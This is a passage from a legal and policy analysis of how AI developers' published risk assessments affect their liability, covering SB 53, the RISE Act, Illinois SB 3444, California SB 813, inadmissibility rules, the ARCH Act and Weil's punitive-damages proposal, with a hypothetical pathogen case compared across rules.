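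The European code gives developers more confidentiality. The most damaging details go to the AI Office, which has to protect them, and the public may see only a summary. But under the revised Product Liability Directive, someone injured in Europe could ask a court to order the developer to disclose its own copy. Breaking the voluntary code would not by itself trigger the directive's presumption that a product was defective, although breaking the AI Act might. European claimants can also read anything a developer posts online to comply with California's law.

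### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic complies with SB 53 through its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Anthropic, the compliance framework covers cyberattacks, nuclear weapons and harmful manipulation, none of which has a threshold in the scaling policy. Manipulation appears in the European code but not in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so Anthropic probably wrote the compliance framework for European regulators as well.

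Anthropic's explanation of the two documents does not mention liability, but keeping them separate has an apparent legal advantage. A developer can be penalized for breaking its SB 53 framework, and the violation might support a presumption of negligence, so an ambitious promise carries less legal risk in a separate document. A separate policy is also easier to revise. Anthropic changed its scaling policy in February 2026, and if that policy had been its SB 53 framework, the company would have had to publish a justification for any material change within 30 days.

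More ordinary explanations include the need to cover the subjects that regulators specify. Anthropic's June proposal is also evidence against a purely defensive motive, because it recommends that complying with federal rules not protect developers from liability under state law.

A court might not fully accept the separation between Anthropic's SB 53 framework and its Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and the Responsible Scaling Policy arguably fits that definition. The Attorney General could therefore argue that Anthropic must comply with both documents. Anthropic would answer that the statute requires one framework and that it has clearly identified which document that is.

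Even if Anthropic won that argument, SB 53's ban on misleading statements would apply to the voluntary policy too. An injured plaintiff could also show a jury both documents and ask why Anthropic left a precaution it considers best practice out of its legally binding framework.

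## Safe-harbor proposals: ways to protect developers that publish risk assessments

A safe harbor protects defendants from some liability if they meet stated conditions, such as publishing a risk assessment. American legislators have proposed several for AI developers since 2025. Of the three most relevant bills, two stalled, and California enacted the third only after removing the safe harbor.

All three bills would have helped developers avoid paying for harm, but the worry about publication is narrower, namely that a jury will read the risk report. A rule that keeps the report out of evidence would address that worry more directly. Congress has passed such rules for other industries, though there is little evidence that they make companies more candid.

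### Immunity for errors in professional work

U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, in June 2025. The bill would make a developer immune from civil suits over errors its AI product makes while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or an engineer, is using it to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card describing the product's tests, limitations and safeguards, as well as the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including any hidden from users. It could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing.

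Suppose a doctor relies on an AI product that recommends a fatal dose of a drug. The patient's family could still sue the doctor. If they also sued the developer, the developer would ask the judge to dismiss the claim, citing its published documents. The family could defeat the immunity by proving recklessness or willful misconduct, and the bill would not affect a fraud claim.

The developer would also lose its immunity if it discovered a serious new type of failure, did not update its documents within 30 days, and thereby caused the death. This is the most useful part of the bill for encouraging candor. Under existing law, a cautious lawyer might advise a company to say little about a newly discovered failure. The RISE Act would give the company a reason to disclose it, since the company could lose its immunity by staying silent.

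Lummis denied that the RISE Act creates "blanket immunity" in her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025). The bill would do little for a developer worried about catastrophic risk, because it covers AI used by professionals serving clients, which excludes a criminal who makes a pathogen. It might apply if an engineer used AI to design a dam that later collapsed. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, a page from the science policy news service FYI, lists no cosponsors and no action after the bill's introduction.

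### Immunity for catastrophes

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), in February 2026. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly. Critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

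To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a summary of the test results at release. These conditions are easy to meet. The protocol needs only a "high-level summary" of the tests, thresholds and safeguards, and the developer may redact proprietary information. The developer can skip both documents if it does not reasonably foresee that the model will differ materially from one it has already evaluated. Because the bill mentions following the protocol only before release, a developer that switched off a filter a month after release would apparently stay immune unless the victims could prove recklessness.

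The threshold also means that a careless developer could owe less for a larger disaster. If a pathogen killed 90 people and seriously injured nobody else, the families could sue for negligence, but they could not if it killed 100.

At trial, the plaintiffs would try to prove recklessness, and the developer's published warning would help them show that it knew of the danger. A developer would therefore have to publish its test results to get the immunity, even though reporting them frankly could help to defeat it. A developer would be safest publishing a document that showed it had already dealt with every risk it found.

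OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026. It told Wired that the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that fault typically does not matter when a company engages in a highly dangerous activity, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness sets "the bar very low" for developers.

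In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that the company did not support the liability safe harbor in SB 3444 (Miller, *It's just a bill*, 2026). On May 22, the Senate returned the bill to the committee that assigns bills, and it has not moved since (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Illinois instead enacted SB 315, a transparency law (JURIST, *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*, 2026). SB 315 largely mirrors California's SB 53 but also requires large developers to hire outside auditors every year.

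Immunity could return at the federal level. In *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California's AI rules*, an article that Sen. Jerry McNerney's office reposted, the policy analyst Dean Ball calls a federal standard that shields developers from most liability the "lowest-hanging fruit" for the industry to rally behind. Anthropic would oppose even a weaker federal shield, since it rejected both immunity and a presumption against liability in its June proposal.

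### A presumption of due care

State Senator Jerry McNerney's March 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate private organizations to certify AI models and applications. A developer could then have defeated an injury suit by showing that its model was certified when the injury occurred, unless the plaintiff proved intentional misconduct.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) strongly criticized that version. The analysis describes a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but uses it on the road anyway. If one of the vehicles killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The bill's sponsor, the nonprofit Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying organizations. Opponents included two groups that rarely agree about liability, the California Chamber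 of Commerce and the state's association of plaintiffs' lawyers.

McNerney agreed to replace the complete defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. A plaintiff could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it.

A presumption of this kind does little in a negligence case. Some presumptions shift the burden of proof to the other side, but here the plaintiff already has to prove carelessness. Others disappear once the other side produces contrary evidence. The committee's wording seems to describe this second type, but a plaintiff without contrary evidence would lose anyway. Evidence that a developer published a warning and then rejected a safeguard might be enough to remove the presumption. The certificate could still influence a jury, but a developer could offer it as evidence of care without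 any presumption.

Later amendments removed the presumption. The final version of the bill, which became law in September 2026, provides only that an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a suit over harm from AI, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). That is close to what the plaintiffs' lawyers wanted in 2025, when they argued that courts could already consider whether a company had followed good safety standards.

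The certification scheme is voluntary and takes effect on January 1, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The state has until 2028 to decide how to choose the auditors. By the July 2026 hearing, AI safety groups supported the bill and technology trade associations opposed it, according to *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The software trade group BSA objected that a state-specific scheme was premature and lacked safeguards to ensure the auditors were competent.

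### Keeping the report out of evidence

A rule of inadmissibility would let victims sue but bar them from using the published report to prove fault. They would have to prove what the developer knew and did with other evidence, such as test logs and testimony. None of the three AI bills takes this approach, but several federal statutes do.

Congress passed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act in 1998, when companies were reluctant to tell one another whether their computers would fail in 2000. If a company labeled a written statement as a "year 2000 readiness disclosure", private plaintiffs generally could not use it against the company to prove that its contents were true. A plaintiff suing over a false readiness statement had to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the company had known it was false, meant to deceive, or been reckless about its accuracy. Neither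 rule applied to government enforcement suits.

An AI version with the same wording would have a large gap. It would stop a plaintiff from using a system card to prove that a model could help make a pathogen. But the plaintiff could argue that they were offering the card only to prove that the developer had notice of the danger, whether or not the card was accurate. The statute would also have to bar this use, which is the one developers fear most.

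Railroads have broader protection. They must report accidents to the federal government, and since 1910 a statute has kept those reports out of damages suits over the accidents they describe. An injured passenger can still question the crew and obtain the maintenance records. A similar rule covers the accident reports of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, but that rule exists partly to keep a government agency from deciding private lawsuits. The railroad rule is the closer model for AI developers because it protects a report that the law requires the company itself to make.

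Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send a confidential analysis of a medical error to a registered patient safety organization. With few exceptions, a plaintiff cannot obtain the analysis or use it in court, but can still obtain the patient's medical records. Developers could use a similar system to tell one another about near misses, but it would not protect a published system card, and the public would learn less from it than it does under SB 53.

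A rule that made published risk assessments inadmissible would still leave developers with much of the exposure that publication creates, unless it also barred plaintiffs from quoting the assessments in their complaints. A complaint does not have to consist of admissible evidence, so a plaintiff could use a published assessment to get past a motion to dismiss and then obtain the developer's internal records in discovery.

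Congress dealt with a related problem in a law on dangerous roads. Local governments had to identify their most hazardous locations to get federal money for repairs, and they worried that accident victims would use the lists against them. In 1987, Congress made the lists inadmissible as evidence. Some state courts still let plaintiffs obtain them in discovery, so Congress prohibited that too in 1991.

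The US Supreme Court upheld the law in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003). Ignacio Guillen's wife had died at a Washington State intersection that the county had already requested federal money to improve. The Court held that the law protected material the county had collected for the federal program, but not reports the sheriff had collected for other purposes. An AI statute would need a similar boundary. If it covered every test result that ended up in a published report, a developer could keep its most damaging results out of evidence by including them in one.

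### Whether protection makes companies more candid

Experience with these statutes is not very encouraging. In early 1999, months after the year 2000 law took effect, a special Senate committee complained that companies were still disclosing too little. It reported that companies commonly cited fear of lawsuits and of losing business to competitors. That July, Congress passed another statute limiting liability for the computer failures themselves.

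In 1989, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that railroads were underreporting injuries and accidents, even though the law had kept their reports from juries for almost 80 years. Railroads had reasons besides lawsuits to underreport, such as avoiding regulators' attention and protecting their safety statistics. Similarly, an AI developer's risk assessment could still embarrass it in front of customers and regulators even if a safe harbor kept the assessment from a jury.

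The results for hospitals are better. A 2019 report by the federal health department's inspector general found that more than half of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organization. Most of those hospitals said the organization's feedback had helped prevent further harm. This suggests that hospitals find the system useful, but it doesn't show how much less they would have reported without the privilege.

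The most encouraging evidence comes from the 1995 securities safe harbor for forecasts. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson found in 2001 that high-technology companies issued more earnings and sales forecasts after it took effect. But investors reward companies for useful forecasts, and it is less clear who would reward a developer for describing how its model could help a terrorist.

Many states have also made doctors' apologies inadmissible, hoping that patients who received an apology would be less likely to sue. Benjamin McMichael, Larry Van Horn and W. Kip Viscusi reported in 2019 that these laws did not reduce malpractice risk, and that doctors who did not perform surgery became more likely to be sued. One plausible explanation is that patients learn from an apology that something went wrong and then find other evidence of it. A published AI risk assessment could likewise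 lead plaintiffs to other evidence, even if the assessment itself were inadmissible.

### Liability without fault

Another way to make warnings matter less in court is to stop requiring victims to prove fault. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, a model bill that states could adopt. The bill declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous and makes developers strictly liable for any catastrophic harm their models cause.

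The ARCH Act's thresholds include 100 deaths and $1 billion in property damage, the same figures as in SB 3444. Once the harm was that large, even a careful developer would have to pay under the ARCH Act, whereas a merely careless one could escape liability under SB 3444. Harm can build up over 12 months under the ARCH Act, so 100 separate deaths in a year could count.

The institute's main argument, in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), is that proving negligence is an "impossible burden" because developers keep their design and safety decisions inside their own labs. "Impossible" is an exaggeration, since plaintiffs can obtain some internal records through discovery. Strict liability would most help the victims of a developer that has published nothing, because they could sue without knowing what it had foreseen or which safeguards it had rejected.

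If victims don't have to prove fault, a written warning adds little to the compensation a developer owes them. The developer would have to pay for a catastrophe whether or not it had published a detailed warning, so it would gain little by keeping quiet.

Publishing a risk assessment could still help plaintiffs. Victims would have to prove that the model caused the harm, and a published finding about what the model could do might help them. A developer that releases its model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy, would be strictly liable only for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes, and plaintiffs could use its warnings to prove that a catastrophe was foreseeable. Because the model bill leaves existing claims in place, a plaintiff who wanted punitive damages could also sue for negligence and use the warning to show that the developer consciously disregarded other people's safety.

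Several other proposals would expand liability, though only some would remove the need to prove fault. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over careless design, failure to warn, broken express promises and unreasonably dangerous defects. A developer's published assurances could matter a great deal to a claim over a broken promise, as could its warnings to the other claims. In Illinois, H.B. 5044 would let people hold chatbot providers strictly liable for harm their chatbots cause, according to the privacy group EPIC (2026), which supports the bill.

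The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). That description fits the attack on Hugging Face well, but it applies less naturally to an attack in which a model helps a criminal who asks.

### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

Strict liability alone would not make a developer pay in full for a catastrophe whose damages exceeded its assets. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, addressed this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He supports strict liability and compulsory insurance, but his most original suggestion is to award punitive damages in smaller cases, even without malice, if the accident revealed a risk of a disaster too large for anyone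 to compensate.

The calculation can be simplified to

punitive damages = (P × L) ÷ Q,

where P is the probability of the uncompensable disaster, L is the loss it would cause, and Q is the probability of a smaller accident that leads to a successful lawsuit. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, so that the expected loss is $100 million. It also has a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident of the same kind. To make the developer bear the $100 million in advance, a court would have to award $10 billion in punitive damages each time the smaller accident happened.

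This would give developers a financial reason to prevent disasters that they could never pay for. It could also make publication much more expensive. The court would need an estimate of P, and the developer's own risk report would be an obvious source. If the developer had reported 1 in 100,000, the award would be $10 billion, but if it had reported 1 in 1,000,000, the award would be $1 billion. A company could save $9 billion by publishing the lower number, so courts would need estimates from people who did not stand to gain from them.

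Constitutional limits on punitive damages would make it hard for American courts to adopt the formula anyway. If the smaller accident caused $50 million in compensable harm, the punitive award would be 200 times the compensation, and most of it would be for harm that nobody has suffered yet.

Weil has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to expand developers' liability, according to Munis. Weil called the approach in SB 3444 "pretty indefensible", because it would give developers near-total protection in exchange for very little.

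### One attack under different rules

To illustrate the differences, suppose a developer publishes a system card reporting that its model could help someone with basic training make a known pathogen. Its engineers recommend a second filter costing $5 million, but an executive rejects it. A year later, an attacker uses the model to make the pathogen and kills 150 people.

In this hypothetical case, the families' compensation would come to $1.5 billion, and the developer can pay it. The developer met each proposal's publication requirements and had a certificate where one was available. The families can prove that the attacker used this model and that the second filter would have stopped him, and the court accepts that the developer owed them a duty of care.

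| Rule | Who bears the $1.5 billion loss | Can the jury see the system card? | What the developer has reason to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing negligence law | The developer, if rejecting the filter was careless | Yes | Accurate results, but few promises |
| RISE Act | Same as existing law, since the attacker was not a professional serving a client | Yes | More about errors in professional work, but nothing extra about weapons |
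| SB 3444 | The families, unless the developer was reckless | Yes, to help prove recklessness | A modest protocol and reassuring summaries |
| SB 813, with the 2025 presumption | Probably the same as existing law, because the families have contrary evidence | Yes | Whatever the certifier requires |
| SB 813, as enacted | Same as existing law, but the jury may hear about an audit | Yes | Enough to do well in an audit |
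| A broad inadmissibility rule | The developer, if other evidence proves carelessness | No | Franker warnings, if the rule also restricts indirect use |
| ARCH Act | The developer, even if it was careful | Yes, if it is relevant to causation or a separate negligence claim | Franker warnings, but little about rejected safeguards |
| Weil's proposal | The developer, which may also owe punitive damages for the risk of something worse | Yes, and its estimates could affect the punitive damages | Low estimates, unless outsiders check them |

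The executive's rejection of the filter matters more than the system card under most of these rules. If the families have the engineers' recommendation and the executive's reply, they can prove carelessness under existing law without showing the jury the card. The inadmissibility rule would make little difference to them unless it covered those messages too. They might even prove recklessness under SB 3444, depending on what the executive knew about the danger and why he rejected such a cheap remedy.

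The card would matter more if the families had less other evidence. If the executive had rejected the filter in an unrecorded conversation, for example, the families would need the card to show that the company knew why a filter was necessary, and they might lose the case if a rule made the card inadmissible.

### Objections to protecting developers

The committee that analyzed SB 813 predicted "check-the-box" safety, in which a company does only what it must to get protection. SB 3444 could encourage this because nobody would check a protocol's quality before a disaster. The RISE Act would require a model card to be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers, which would be a low standard if every developer published vague model cards. Outside audits would help, but the committee warned that certifiers competing for customers might lower their standards.

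An inadmissibility rule is less vulnerable to this problem because it gives developers little benefit for publishing vague reports. Keeping a report from a jury helps the developer only if the report contains something a plaintiff would want to use, and a vague report contains little of that.

Immunity also leaves people harmed by someone else's carelessness without compensation. A legislature could create a fund to compensate them, as Congress did for childhood vaccine injuries in 1986. A tax on each dose pays for that fund, and manufacturers get substantial protection from lawsuits. Neither the RISE Act nor SB 3444 includes a fund. A fund for AI catastrophes would be much harder to design, because vaccine injuries are rare and their number is predictable, while a single AI disaster could exhaust the fund.

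SB 53 weakens an argument that supporters of an inadmissibility rule could make, which is that the rule leaves victims no worse off than if the developer had written nothing. Large developers must now publish summaries of their assessments, so protecting everything they publish would take evidence away from victims in exchange for documents the public already gets. Any benefit would have to come from developers writing more candidly, and SB 53's good-faith exception already gives them some protection against penalties for honest mistakes.

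The deterrence objection is strongest against immunity. A company that cannot lose a negligence suit has less reason to pay for safeguards, and according to the SB 813 analysis, a business using a certified model would have a reason not to investigate its dangers. A group of academics and civil society experts who supported SB 813 replied that independent experts could update safety standards faster than government agencies can. That is a reason to have the standards, but the enacted version keeps them without immunity. A developer could also point out that negligence law already does little to deter it from causing harm beyond what it can pay for, but SB 3444 would weaken that deterrent further for the largest disasters.

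A narrower inadmissibility rule would avoid many of these drawbacks. It could apply to findings of danger that the law doesn't require a developer to publish, but not to assurances, internal test records or decisions about safeguards. The families in the hypothetical case could then still show the jury the executive's decision to save $5 million, and a state could still sue over a false claim that the filter was running.
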